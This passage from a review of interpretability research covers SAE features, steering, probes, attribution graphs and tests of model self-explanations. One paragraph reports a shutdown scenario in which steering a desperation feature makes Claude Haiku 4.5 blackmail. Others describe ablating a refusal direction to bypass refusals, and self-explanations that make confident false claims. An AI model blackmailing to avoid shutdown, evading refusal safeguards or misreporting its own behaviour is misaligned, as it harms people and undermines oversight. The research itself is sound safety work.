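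Descriptions written from activating texts usually did better on the input test, and those written from effects did better on the output test, often by a wide margin. Combining all the evidence generally worked best on both. The researchers also compared the two kinds of description by hand for 100 features, using only descriptions that had passed both tests. The two descriptions were similar for 41 features and had no clear relation for 13. For the other 46, the output-based description was more general or added a different aspect.

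Gur-Arieh and colleagues acknowledge that the output test is noisy. Their methods can also only describe effects that show up as words, so a feature that tracks position in a sentence, for instance, would be hard to describe.

### Downstream connections

VocabProj shows a feature's direct effect on the output, but much of its influence passes through features in later layers. The Anthropic researchers used this indirect influence to explain the two "green" features. Feature A connects to later features for writing hex colour codes, while Feature B connects to features for naming colours, including one that promotes saying "green".

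To measure these connections, the researchers calculated how strongly each feature's output feeds into later features, then weighted the result by how the features fire together on ordinary text. They tested whether this information helps to predict steering on ten groups of three to five look-alike features. In each group, suppressing only one of the features had an effect on a given prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the candidates from most to least likely to be that feature, and the researchers scored its ranking as

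(rank of the correct feature − 1) / (number of candidates − 1)

which is 0 for a perfect ranking and averages 0.5 for random guessing.

| Information Opus had about each feature | Average score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Texts that activate it most | 0.457 |
| Those texts and the words it directly promotes | 0.446 |
| Those texts and its downstream features | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

With the usual evidence, Opus did barely better than chance. Downstream features helped only slightly. In a group of four, the correct feature's average rank would improve from about 2.4 to 2.1. The researchers deliberately grouped similar features, so the usual evidence may work better on ordinary ones. The sample of ten groups is also small, and Anthropic asks readers to treat the work as preliminary.

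The same post applies the method to a safety test in which an AI assistant learns that it will be shut down and that the person responsible is having an affair. Claude Haiku 4.5 normally recognises the scenario as a test and refuses to blackmail anyone. The researchers found several features related to desperation, but only one had downstream connections that suggested acting on desperation instead of discussing it. Strengthening that feature made the model use blackmail, but strengthening the others did not. An auditor who chose a feature to monitor by its description alone could easily have picked one with no effect on this behaviour.

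Even a successful steering test leaves doubt about what a feature represents. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) describes several directions linked to refusal that point different ways in activation space. Steering with any of them makes the model refuse more often, including on harmless requests, and they differ mainly in the style of refusal they produce. Inducing refusal by steering with a direction is therefore weak evidence that the model itself relies on that direction. SAEs with partly random directions also did as well as trained ones on causal editing, as the previous section described. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adds that intervening on a feature often affects several behaviours at once, and that the same intervention can work on one input and fail on a similar one.

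### Dependence on data and random seed

A feature's apparent meaning can also depend on which texts a researcher looks at. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied neurons in BERT, an early language model from Google, in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. The questions from the website Quora that most activated neuron 221 were about the meaning of songs. The top-activating sentences from Wikipedia described events and began with a date, while those from novels described people taking out objects such as a business card or a walkie-talkie.

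Neuron 221 was not unusual. When annotators looked at a neuron's ten most activating sentences from one dataset, they agreed 80% of the time that the sentences shared a pattern, compared with 14% for random sets of sentences. But the patterns changed with the dataset, and the average neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns across four datasets. Random directions in activation space showed patterns about as often as neurons did, at 82%.

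Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion partly to the layout of BERT's activation space. Each dataset occupies its own region, where similar sentences lie close together. The sentences furthest along almost any direction therefore tend to come from one cluster and resemble each other, and that cluster changes with the dataset.

An SAE's training data also affects which features it learns. In *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, Kissane and colleagues (2024) trained two SAEs on the same small chat model, Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, one using web text and the other using conversations with chatbots. They tested whether either SAE would find the model's refusal direction, the difference between the model's average activations on harmful and harmless instructions. Earlier work had shown that removing this direction stops a model from refusing.

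The SAE trained on conversations had a feature close to the refusal direction, and ablating it bypassed refusals slightly better than ablating the refusal direction itself. The SAE trained on web text had no such feature. Its closest match seemed to respond to mentions of harm in general, and ablating that feature was less effective at bypassing refusals. It took more than 32 features from the web-text SAE to approximate the refusal direction better than the single feature from the conversation SAE did. Harmful instructions are rare in web text, so an SAE trained on it gains little from a feature for them. The experiment compared what the two SAEs learned and did not test whether a refusal feature found in conversations keeps its meaning on web text.

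Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, measured how much an SAE's features depend on its random starting weights. They trained SAEs that differed only in those weights, then matched the features of one SAE to the most similar features of another, in pairs that maximized overall similarity. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with its partner's. Two SAEs with 32,768 features each, trained on the small model Pythia 160M, shared 42% of their features. For larger SAEs trained on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%.

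Training more SAEs only slowly reduced the share of features without a match. With nine SAEs, about 35% of the features in a typical one still had no match in any of the others. Shared features tended to have better descriptions, but the descriptions of some unshared features also scored well. One unshared feature fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description had a detection score of 0.865.

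Some researchers had hoped to list every feature in a model and use the list to check claims about its overall behaviour, such as that it will never lie. Paulo and Belrose's results make this much harder. If a feature for lying is missing from one SAE's dictionary, the model may still represent lying, and an SAE trained with a different random seed might have found the feature.

### Comparisons with simple probes

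A feature could still be useful even if it isn't part of a unique or complete list. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether SAE features could detect harmful intent in requests to Gemma 2 9B, including requests unlike those used for training. They expected a classifier built from a few features to ignore accidental patterns in the training data and so work better on unfamiliar requests.

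The training set had 4,046 requests, some with jailbreaks (wording meant to get round a model's refusals). The unfamiliar set had 3,850 requests from other sources, with different jailbreaks. It also included requests that looked harmful but had harmless purposes, such as repeating a text in capital letters.

An ordinary linear probe had an AUROC of 1.0 in training and 0.999 on the unfamiliar set. A classifier using a single SAE feature could not fit the training data. One using about 20 features was nearly perfect on familiar requests but noticeably worse on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had expected. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half the gap. Part of the problem was that the SAE discards information. A linear probe trained on its reconstructions scored 0.048 lower on the unfamiliar set than one trained on the original activations.

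Smith and colleagues could not tell whether the SAE had failed to learn a concept that the model uses or the model has no single concept of harmful intent. Either way, they decided to make SAE research a lower priority.

Harmful intent is only one concept. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) ran a broader test on 113 datasets. It considered a practitioner who tries several kinds of classifier and uses the one that does best on validation data, and it tested whether adding SAE classifiers to the options would improve performance on new data. With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner would choose an SAE classifier for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average performance would fall slightly.

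SAEs also gave no benefit on average when training examples were few or one class was rare. In direct comparisons with logistic regression, they did no better when some labels were wrong. They did worse on eight datasets where the test inputs differed systematically from the training inputs, such as by being in another language. *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* reports that promising results for SAEs repeatedly disappeared once the researchers tried hard to build a strong baseline. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* reports more mixed results for one concept, whether a question is answerable. Probes beat SAE features within each domain, but the features performed inconsistently in new domains.

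### Replies to the negative results

One reply is that AxBench tested the descriptions as much as the features. Wu and colleagues themselves attribute part of the SAEs' poor performance to automatic descriptions, which often name single words and miss broader concepts. Jørgensen and Hansen replaced these descriptions with the tags users give their posts on 11 Stack Exchange forums. They looked for features that fire often in posts with a given tag and rarely in others, then kept only the best matches.

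On several forums, steering with these features scored about as well as LoRA did in AxBench, though below prompting. Jørgensen and Hansen had also filtered the features by a measure of their effect on outputs, but removing this filter made only a modest difference. So for well-chosen features, firing on a concept was a fairly good sign that the feature also promoted it.

This weakens AxBench's conclusion about SAEs, but the comparison with LoRA isn't direct, because the LoRA figure comes from AxBench's original concepts rather than the Stack Exchange tags. The tags may be easier to steer towards, since prompting also did better with them. The result covers only a small selection of features, so it doesn't show that a typical description predicts a feature's effect.

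Another reply is that probes are the wrong comparison, because a probe can only look for a concept that someone has already thought of. *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) takes this view. For example, while preparing their data, Smith and colleagues noticed that one of the features that best separated harmful from harmless requests seemed to respond to question marks, and they realised that only the harmless requests contained questions. They fixed the problem before training the classifiers, so the SAE probably helped the linear probe that later beat it.

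Smith and colleagues doubt they would have noticed the question marks using linear probes alone. But Kantamneni and colleagues found similar faults in their datasets without an SAE, by running an ordinary probe over a large collection of text and reading the passages that activated it most.

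## How a single output is explained and how the explanation is checked

An output depends on the whole input and on many features, so explaining it involves working out how much each part of the input and each feature contributed. Some methods score parts of the input, such as words or pixels, without looking inside the network. Others trace the output back through the features that were active on that input.

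### Scores for parts of the input

Suppose a model predicts a tomato plant's yield in kilograms from x litres of water a day and y doses of fertiliser:

f(x, y) = 4x − x² + xy

For a plant that gets 3 litres and one dose, the prediction is 6 kg. An input attribution divides this result between water and fertiliser. (Many papers call such inputs features, so these methods often go by the name "feature attribution".)

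Shapley values, which come from game theory, compare the prediction with a baseline, such as no water and no fertiliser. The calculation switches the inputs from their baseline values to their real ones, one at a time, and averages what each input adds over every possible order. The model predicts 0 kg with neither, 3 kg with water alone, 0 kg with fertiliser alone and 6 kg with both. Water therefore adds 3 kg if it comes first and 6 kg if it comes second, while fertiliser adds 0 kg or 3 kg:

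water: ½ × (3 + 6) = 4.5

fertiliser: ½ × (0 + 3) = 1.5

The two values add up to 6 kg, the difference from the baseline. SHAP, a popular method built on Shapley values, averages over baselines taken from the training data.

A gradient score is the slope of the output as one input changes slightly, so it needs no baseline. The slope is 4 − 2x + y = −1 for water and x = 3 for fertiliser. A little more water would lower the yield, even though water has the larger Shapley value. The two scores are consistent because the plant would produce no tomatoes without water but already gets too much.

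Integrated Gradients combines the two ideas. It averages the gradient along a straight line from the baseline b to the input x, then multiplies by the distance travelled:

IGⱼ = (xⱼ − bⱼ) × average of ∂f/∂xⱼ along the line

In this example it also gives water 4.5 and fertiliser 1.5. The scores from both methods depend heavily on the baseline. If the baseline is a plant that gets 2 litres of water and no fertiliser, water's score falls from 4.5 to −0.5.

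### When these scores are no better than guessing

Water's 4.5 does not establish that more water would help. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that such inferences can be no more reliable than guessing. The paper cites a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the survival result.

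The theorem covers methods with two properties, completeness and linearity. Completeness means the scores add up to the difference between the output and the average output on the baseline. Linearity means if a model is a sum of separate functions, one per input, each input gets the score it would get if its function were the whole model. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

Under completeness, two models that respond differently to an input can get the same score for it. Without fertiliser, the tomato model predicts 4x − x², which is 0 at no water and 3 at 3 litres. A model that predicts x gives the same two values, so water must get a score of 3 in both. But at 3 litres, extra water lowers the predicted yield in the first model and raises it in the second, and someone who sees only the score cannot tell which model they have.

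Linearity extends the argument to models with many inputs. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for any behaviour near the input and any score, some model has both. They assume that part of the baseline lies outside the neighbourhood of interest, and that the class of possible models is flexible enough to behave differently in the two regions. Ordinary neural networks of moderate size meet the second condition.

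Suppose a user relies on the score to decide whether raising an input raises the output. Let specificity be the chance of accepting this hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity the chance of rejecting it when it is false, each for the least favourable model. The theorem is

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin flip gets 0.5 for both, so no rule based on the score can guarantee a better trade-off than a coin.

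This is a worst-case result, and training might produce models for which the scores are informative. Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets. They used the scores to predict whether raising or lowering an input would increase the output more, and whether the output was sensitive to the input at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every case. Gradients and other local methods did much better on some of the five tabular datasets, but no method did well on the three image datasets. The image result may have little relevance to practical uses, because the experiments changed a single pixel at a time.

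The theorem does not apply in some cases. For a linear model, all these methods recover the behaviour exactly, and a gradient is reliable for a small enough change to the input of any smooth model. For larger changes, the user can run the model on the changed input. For example, the tomato model predicts 5.89 kg at 3.1 litres, which answers the question about water.

Checking a whole range of changes takes more queries. Suppose that somewhere in a range of width δ the output moves by at least ε, and that it never changes faster than L per unit of input. Bilodeau and colleagues show that n random queries can detect this with probability

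1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and L = 1, five queries give a 92% chance. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs that change together, reaching an estimated 20,000 for ten pixels. Queries also show only what the model does with a changed input. To learn which steps led to an output, researchers have to look inside the model.

### Tracing an output through the network

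*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) introduced Anthropic's method for drawing an attribution graph, a diagram of how features influenced each other and the output on one prompt. A language model has attention layers, which move information between tokens, and MLP layers, which process each token separately. The method replaces the MLP layers with a cross-layer transcoder. Unlike a sparse autoencoder, the transcoder learns to imitate what the MLP layers do to their input, and each of its features can contribute to several later layers.

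The substitute's errors build up from layer to layer. For an 18-layer research model, the substitute's most likely next token matched the original's on about half of the test prompts. Researchers therefore add correction terms for each prompt they study to make up for the errors. They also freeze the attention patterns, which determine which tokens information comes from, at their original values. The corrected substitute gives exactly the same output as the original model on that prompt. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) explains that the match holds only for that prompt, because the corrections are different for every input.

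The nodes of the graph are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the correction terms (called error nodes) and the possible outputs. The connection from a feature s to a later feature t has the strength

edge(s → t) = aₛ × w(s → t)

where aₛ is how active s is and w(s → t) is how much each unit of s adds to the input of t. All the connections into a feature add up to its total input.

A short prompt can produce millions of connections, so the researchers prune the graph. They take the absolute strength of each connection and rescale the connections into each node to add up to 1. If N is the table of rescaled strengths, the influence of every node on every other, through paths of any length, is

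N + N² + N³ + … = (I − N)⁻¹ − I

Researchers remove nodes and connections with little influence on the output. The smaller graph typically has a tenth of the nodes and explains 20% less of the behaviour. Finally, they group features with similar roles by hand, a step that *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) tries to automate.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, using a transcoder with 30 million features. The model completed the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to promote "Austin". Features for Dallas also connected directly to "Austin", as if the model had partly memorised the answer.

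The researchers then intervened on the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the features for naming a capital stayed about the same, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model gave answers that were not capitals. They also replaced the Texas features with California features taken from a prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". This test is the most convincing because the graph predicted one specific wrong answer.

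Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The examples they published are successes, and they note that even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

Researchers have since used the method on other kinds of model. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies it to a version of Gemma 3 that takes images as well as text, and *DifFRACT* (2026) applies it to the image generator FLUX.1. Replacing all 32 of the generator's MLP layers preserved the overall composition of its images but changed textures and small objects. Anthropic also experimented with attribution graphs when assessing the alignment of Claude Opus 4.6 in 2026.

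### What the graphs leave out

Error nodes influence the output, but nobody can interpret them or trace where they came from. Researchers use two scores to measure how much they matter. The completeness score, which is unrelated to the completeness property in the theorem, is the share of the inputs to important nodes that comes from features and tokens rather than errors. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that can be traced back to the prompt. If an output depends on a chain of three steps and errors supply 10% of the input at each, the completeness score is 0.9 but the replacement score is 0.9³ ≈ 0.73.

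*Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) compared four transcoder designs on 100 prompts. The best one had a completeness score of 0.902 and a replacement score of 0.617, so about 38% of the influence on the output started at error nodes. The problem can be much worse on unusual inputs, which people often use to test models for safety. When Ameisen and colleagues traced the refusal of a request for malware written in scrambled letters, almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node.

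The graphs also don't explain how attention patterns form, because they treat those patterns as fixed. Given a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly chose option B, 1945. The graph traced the answer to the "B" in the prompt but didn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct. A July 2025 post on the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's interpretability site, extended the graphs to cover how attention patterns form. The post reports that this allowed some analyses that were impossible before, and that many questions about attention remain open.

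The graphs also show only active features, although an inactive feature can be the important one. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features that are on by default. Features for familiar names suppress them. To explain why the model made up an answer about a familiar name, a researcher would need to know why the "can't answer" features were off. Ameisen and colleagues find such features by comparing pairs of prompts, one with a known name and one with an unknown name.

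Even a graph without errors might describe the wrong mechanism. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that the graph directly explains the substitute model, and explains the original model only if the substitute is faithful to it. Matching outputs cannot establish that it is faithful, because two different mechanisms can produce the same outputs.

There is also a specific reason to expect differences. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* used a small network whose steps were known, and found that a cross-layer transcoder can represent a computation with several steps as a sum of one-step shortcuts. In the Dallas case, the same error would hide the Texas step, not invent it. The direct connections from Dallas to Austin are more doubtful, because this error would produce connections like them.

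### Removing, keeping and predicting

Researchers test an explanation by removing the parts it names, which should change the output, or by keeping only those parts, which should preserve it. An incomplete explanation can pass either test alone. Suppose a network contains components A and B, and an explanation names only A:

| How the network works | Output after removing A | Output after keeping only A |
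|---|---|---|
| Either A or B is enough | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Both A and B are needed | Lost | Lost |

The explanation passes the keep-only test and fails the removal test in the first network, and does the reverse in the second. Lindsey and colleagues report that almost every prompt they studied involved several parallel mechanisms, like those in the first network. For example, the answer "basketball" to a question about Michael Jordan's sport came partly from features for Jordan and partly from features for naming any sport.

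A stricter test, described by Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, compares the circuit C with the whole model M after removing the same parts K from both. The difference

|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

should be small for every choice of K within the circuit, where F measures performance on the task. In the first network, removing A leaves the circuit with nothing while the model still works, so the test exposes the missing B. A circuit with n parts has 2ⁿ possible choices of K, however, so researchers can check them all only for small circuits.

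The result of any of these tests also depends on what replaces the removed activation. Suppose a model scores "Austin" above its second choice by a − 3, where a is the activation of some component and equals 4 on the Dallas prompt.

| Replacement for the activation | New value | Margin for "Austin" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 1 |
| Average over questions about capitals | 4 | 1 |
| Average over ordinary text | 1 | −2 |
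| Zero | 0 | −3 |
| The opposite of its value | −4 | −7 |

The component looks irrelevant with the first average and essential with the other replacements because each replacement tests something different. The first average, taken over questions about capitals, tests whether the component helps the model produce Austin rather than another capital, and it does not. Replacing the component with zero tests whether the model needs it at all. The component might only detect that the question is about a capital.

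The choice of replacement also affects keep-only tests. *MechRL* (2026) runs GPT-2 small on a prompt but replaces everything outside the circuit with activations from a corrupted version of that prompt. The circuit scores 1 if the model's predictions stay the same and 0 if they are no better than with every connection replaced. The replacement activations still carry any information the two prompts share. If both prompts ask for a capital, the circuit can score well without the components that detect the request. If the replacements were zeros, the circuit would have to include those components to score well.

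Ameisen and colleagues usually set features to the negative of their normal value. This changes them twice as much as setting them to zero would, and takes them outside their normal range, since features are never negative. They also try several ranges of layers and report the one with the largest effect, which makes it easier to find a change in the expected direction. Some agreement with the graph is guaranteed, because the intervention holds earlier layers at values calculated from the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's output.

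A more demanding test is to predict the sizes of many effects and compare them with the observed ones. Ameisen and colleagues calculated how strongly each feature should influence others, then ablated features in the original model. Predicted and observed effects had a rank correlation of 0.72, so the graphs are fairly good at identifying which connections matter most. They also made the same changes in the original model and in the substitute model built for the prompt. One layer later, the effects in the two models pointed in similar directions, with a cosine of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over further layers. The graphs are therefore less reliable for long chains of steps than for short ones. These tests used only the prompt that produced each graph, so they don't establish whether the same circuit operates on other prompts.

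### Choosing between explanations

Two explanations can pass similar tests and still disagree. Ayonrinde and Jaburi begin with two research groups that studied the same task and proposed incompatible mechanisms for the same model. To help researchers choose between such explanations, they collect criteria from the philosophy of science and define several mathematically.

Accuracy is the probability that an explanation E assigns to the data x, or P(x | E). Precision is the average of log P(x | E) over the data expected if E were true, so it is higher when E makes more definite predictions. In the Dallas case, one explanation is that the model looks up the state and then its capital. After the swap to California, this explanation might give "Sacramento" a 90% chance and divide the rest equally among the other 49 state capitals. A vaguer explanation, that the model uses "geographical features",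 gives each of the 50 capitals a 2% chance. Using natural logarithms, their precision is −0.71 and −3.91. The model answered "Sacramento", so the first explanation is also more accurate, by 90% to 2%. If the model had answered "Phoenix", the vaguer explanation would have been more accurate.

Different definitions of simplicity, such as the number of things an explanation mentions or the length of its full description, can rank explanations differently. Simpler explanations also often cover less. For one prompt about an acronym, Ameisen and colleagues could prune the graph to 236 nodes with a completeness score of 0.87, or to 27 nodes with a score of 0.58. Ayonrinde and Jaburi regard choosing a good simplicity measure as an open problem.

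An explanation is falsifiable if it makes predictions that could turn out wrong. For example, the claim that a model plans its rhymes implies that features for the rhyming word are active before the model writes it, and that changing them changes the word. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in about half of the poems they examined. In the other half, either the model did not plan or the transcoder had no feature for the planned word. Unless the second possibility is ruled out, failing to find a feature does not refute the claim.

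Researchers can also protect an explanation by adding an exception whenever a prediction fails. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore prefer explanations that are hard to vary, meaning that no small edit would increase

log P(x | E) − k(E)

where k(E) is the explanation's complexity. An exception that rescues one prompt improves the first term slightly but makes the explanation more complex.

They also value fruitfulness, the probability an explanation gives to data that was not available when it was proposed. They think research on circuits does well on accuracy and falsifiability, but that researchers give too little attention to fruitfulness.

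## Do explanations help people and models predict outputs?

A simulatability test measures how much an explanation of one output helps predict others. A person or another language model guesses a model's outputs on a set of inputs, first without the explanation and then with it. The explanation has to be about an input outside that set, because an explanation of an output often reveals that output.

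The simulatability gain is the resulting increase in accuracy. Because a predictor who is usually right without the explanation can gain little, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, divide the gain by the room for improvement:

normalised gain = gain / (1 − accuracy without the explanation)

A normalised gain of 1 means that the predictor made no mistakes with the explanation, 0 means that the explanation didn't help, and a negative value means that it made the predictions worse. In their study, two of Google's models explained their own answers, with these results:

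| Model | Accuracy without explanations | Accuracy with explanations | Gain (points) | Normalised gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.63% | 82.44% | 7.81 | 30.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.62% | 79.68% | 8.06 | 28.4% |

For Gemini 3 Flash, the normalised gain is 7.81 / (100 − 74.63), or 30.8%. Gemini 3 Pro has the larger gain before normalisation, but Gemini 3 Flash's explanations removed a larger share of the predictors' errors.

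The normalised gain is unreliable when predictors hardly need help. If a predictor gets 198 of 200 questions right without the explanation, one extra lucky guess produces a normalised gain of 50%.

### People predicting simple classifiers

In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) ran the first experiments that fully isolated the effect of explanations on people's predictions. They trained 32 undergraduates to predict the outputs of two small neural networks. One classified film reviews as positive or negative, and the other classified people by whether they earned more than $50,000 a year.

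In the forward test, participants studied 16 examples with the network's outputs, then predicted its outputs on 16 or 32 new inputs. They then studied the same examples with explanations and predicted the outputs again. In the counterfactual test, they saw an input, the network's output and an altered version of the input. They predicted the output for the altered version, then predicted it again after seeing an explanation of the original output.

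Both networks were right more than 80% of the time, so participants could have scored well by working out the correct answers. To prevent this, Hase and Bansal chose inputs so that each network was wrong on half of them. They also required a prediction for every input, so that a method could not score well by covering only a few easy cases.

The study compared five kinds of explanation. LIME approximates the network near one input with a weighted sum and lists the words or facts with the largest weights. Anchor finds a condition, such as the presence of a certain word, under which the network nearly always gives the same output. The prototype method uses a modified network that classifies each input by its closest stored example, and shows that example. The decision-boundary method shows a series of edits that would flip the output. The composite method combines the other four.

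The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, by dataset and then by type of test. Before seeing explanations, participants were right on about 63% of reviews and 71% of incomes.

| Method | Reviews | Incomes | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 1.0 | **11.3** | 5.7 | 5.3 |
| Anchor | 1.7 | 5.0 | 0.9 | 5.7 |
| Prototype | 3.7 | 1.7 | −2.6 | **9.5** |
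| Decision boundary | −1.9 | 5.3 | −0.9 | 2.5 |
| Composite | 3.8 | 0.3 | −2.1 | 7.4 |

Only the two changes in bold were statistically significant. In 20 comparisons, about one would reach significance by chance even if no method worked, so the two results are weak evidence for either method. The study could also have missed real effects, because its margins of error were about 8 to 13 points in each direction.

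Participants also rated, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed the reasons for an output. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that higher ratings went with more accurate predictions. On the income task, composite explanations had the second-highest average rating, 5.1, but raised accuracy by only 0.3 points.

An explanation can be accurate and still not help people predict the output for an altered input. The review network rated "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive. Anchor's rule for this output was the presence of the word "bittersweet". The altered review replaced "bittersweet" with "teary" and made two other changes, and the network rated it negative. The rule covers only reviews containing "bittersweet", so it gave participants no way to predict the new rating. Across all the methods, 7 of 13 predictions for this review were right.

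### Models explaining themselves

Language models can explain their own answers in ordinary words, and researchers have recently tested whether these self-explanations help predict the models' other answers. The tests mostly use counterfactual simulatability, in which the predictor sees a question, the model's answer and its explanation, then predicts how the model would answer an altered question.

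*Self-CTRL* (2026) counts an explanation as good if it helps others predict the model's behaviour. Its example is a model that refuses a request if and only if the request contains the word "bomb". This is a bad policy, but if the model described it accurately, an auditor could predict which harmless requests it would refuse and which harmful ones it would answer. The paper also proposes rewarding models during training for explanations that help others make such predictions.

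The choice of altered question matters. Suppose a model explains that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because a hummingbird weighs two grams and a pea weighs one. Asking the model whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill would be a poor test of this explanation, because the answer also depends on the model's estimate of a dollar bill's weight. Mayne and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by using pairs of real cases that differed in at most two details, such as a patient's age and blood pressure.

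They tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs, 1,000 from each of seven datasets. The models answered yes-or-no questions about heart disease, diabetes, the return of breast cancer, income, staff leaving a company and bank marketing, and chose who should die in moral dilemmas about traffic accidents. The five predictors were also language models: gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-32B, Gemma 3 27B, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash.

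Every model's explanations helped on average, with gains of 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points and normalised gains of 11.0% to 36.5%. Larger models gave more helpful explanations within the Qwen 3 family, but size made no clear difference among the commercial models.

Mayne and colleagues tested whether an explanation helps only if it comes from the model being predicted. They replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The normalised gain fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. For the GPT-5 family, it fell from 35.9% to 31.7%. The drop is evidence that a model's explanations contain some information about its own behaviour that another model's explanations lack, but roughly nine-tenths of the benefit remained after the swap. Different models may often reach their answers in such cases for similar reasons.

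Sometimes it did matter which model the explanation came from. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would leave. GPT-5.2 emphasised how recently the employee had joined, while Claude mentioned low pay, an entry-level job, age and education. The two models gave different answers about a similar employee with more education and years at the company. All five predictors were right when they had the explanation from the model they were predicting and wrong when they had the other model's.

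Randomness in the models' answers also limits how well anyone can predict them. Mayne and colleagues sampled many answers from Qwen3-32B and estimated that a perfect predictor would have a normalised gain of 77.8%. The gain they measured was 35.6%. For Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 91.0% and 34.9%. Most of the remaining errors were therefore not due to randomness.

The benefit also depended on the predictor. The three open predictors were right 65–68% of the time without explanations and gained about 11 to 12 points with them. GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash started at 78–79% and gained only about 5 points. The difference remains after normalising, since these figures imply normalised gains of 33–36% for the open predictors and 23–24% for the other two. A normalised gain therefore depends on both the explanation and the predictor, and a study with stronger predictors might find less benefit.

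The gains also varied widely by subject. The average normalised gain was 42.8% for diabetes but 6.0% for the moral dilemmas, where Gemma 3 12B's explanations made predictions much worse (−30.4%). In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue straight into four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women were swapped, it chose to swerve into the men.

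Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors were wrong after reading it, which happened in about 6–15% of cases, depending on the model. This doesn't show that the explanation caused the errors, because the measure doesn't account for whether the predictors would have been right without the explanation.

In a further test with Qwen3-32B, the researchers let the altered case differ from the original in up to one, three or five details. The normalised gain fell as the limit rose, so explanations were most useful for cases very like the ones they described. This is discouraging for anyone hoping to learn about a model's overall behaviour from single explanations.

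*Would this change your answer?* (August 2026) tested explanations in a different setting, where predictors read a transcript of a model's behaviour and then judged claims about what the model would do if the input changed. Explanations from Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B-A17B did not help any of the five predictors, which ranged from Gemma 3 12B to Claude Opus 4.8. After further training, the models' explanations helped weak predictors but hurt strong ones, because they contained confident, specific claims about what would change the models' behaviour, and these were often wrong. The paper suggests that the kind of task may explain the difference from the earlier result.

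### Do people benefit as much as models?

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, tested people and models on yes-or-no questions that require some general knowledge. They showed 28 people a question, GPT-4's answer and an altered question, and asked them to predict GPT-4's answer to the altered question. When people also saw GPT-4's explanation, their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, a net change of about 15 answers in 700. Their average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

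Explanations helped when they contained a rule that people could apply to the altered question, but they could also distract people. One participant read an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and concluded from it that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous.

Models in the same role gained far more from explanations. In Hong and Roth's study, the average gain was about 30 percentage points for a weaker judge model and 15 for a stronger one. Some of this may be because the judges guessed more often when they had explanations. They first decided whether they had enough information to infer an answer, and without explanations the weaker judge was right only 40.5% of the time on one type of question, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

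On the questions that people also answered, a model judge made the same prediction as the person only about 60% of the time. Model judges are therefore a poor guide to how much explanations will help people, at least for questions like these.

The gain also depended on how the researchers altered the question. People gained six points when the altered question included extra facts, but lost two when GPT-3.5 had written it. For the stronger judge, the alterations with the largest and most stable gains included changing words such as "all" to "some". It gained much less than the weaker judge when the altered question included extra facts.

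*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, June 2026) compared self-explanations with input attributions. Three small open models answered questions about a Wikipedia passage, and GPT-5 mini predicted their answers to other questions about the same passage. For the attributions, the researchers found the sentence or word that most influenced an answer and quoted it in a fixed template. The table gives the gain in predictions that exactly matched the model's answer, across 1,204 pairs of questions.

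| Explanation | Gain in percentage points, across the three models |
|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning written before the answer | 18.4 to 24.0 |
| Most influential sentence | 9.9 to 16.9 |
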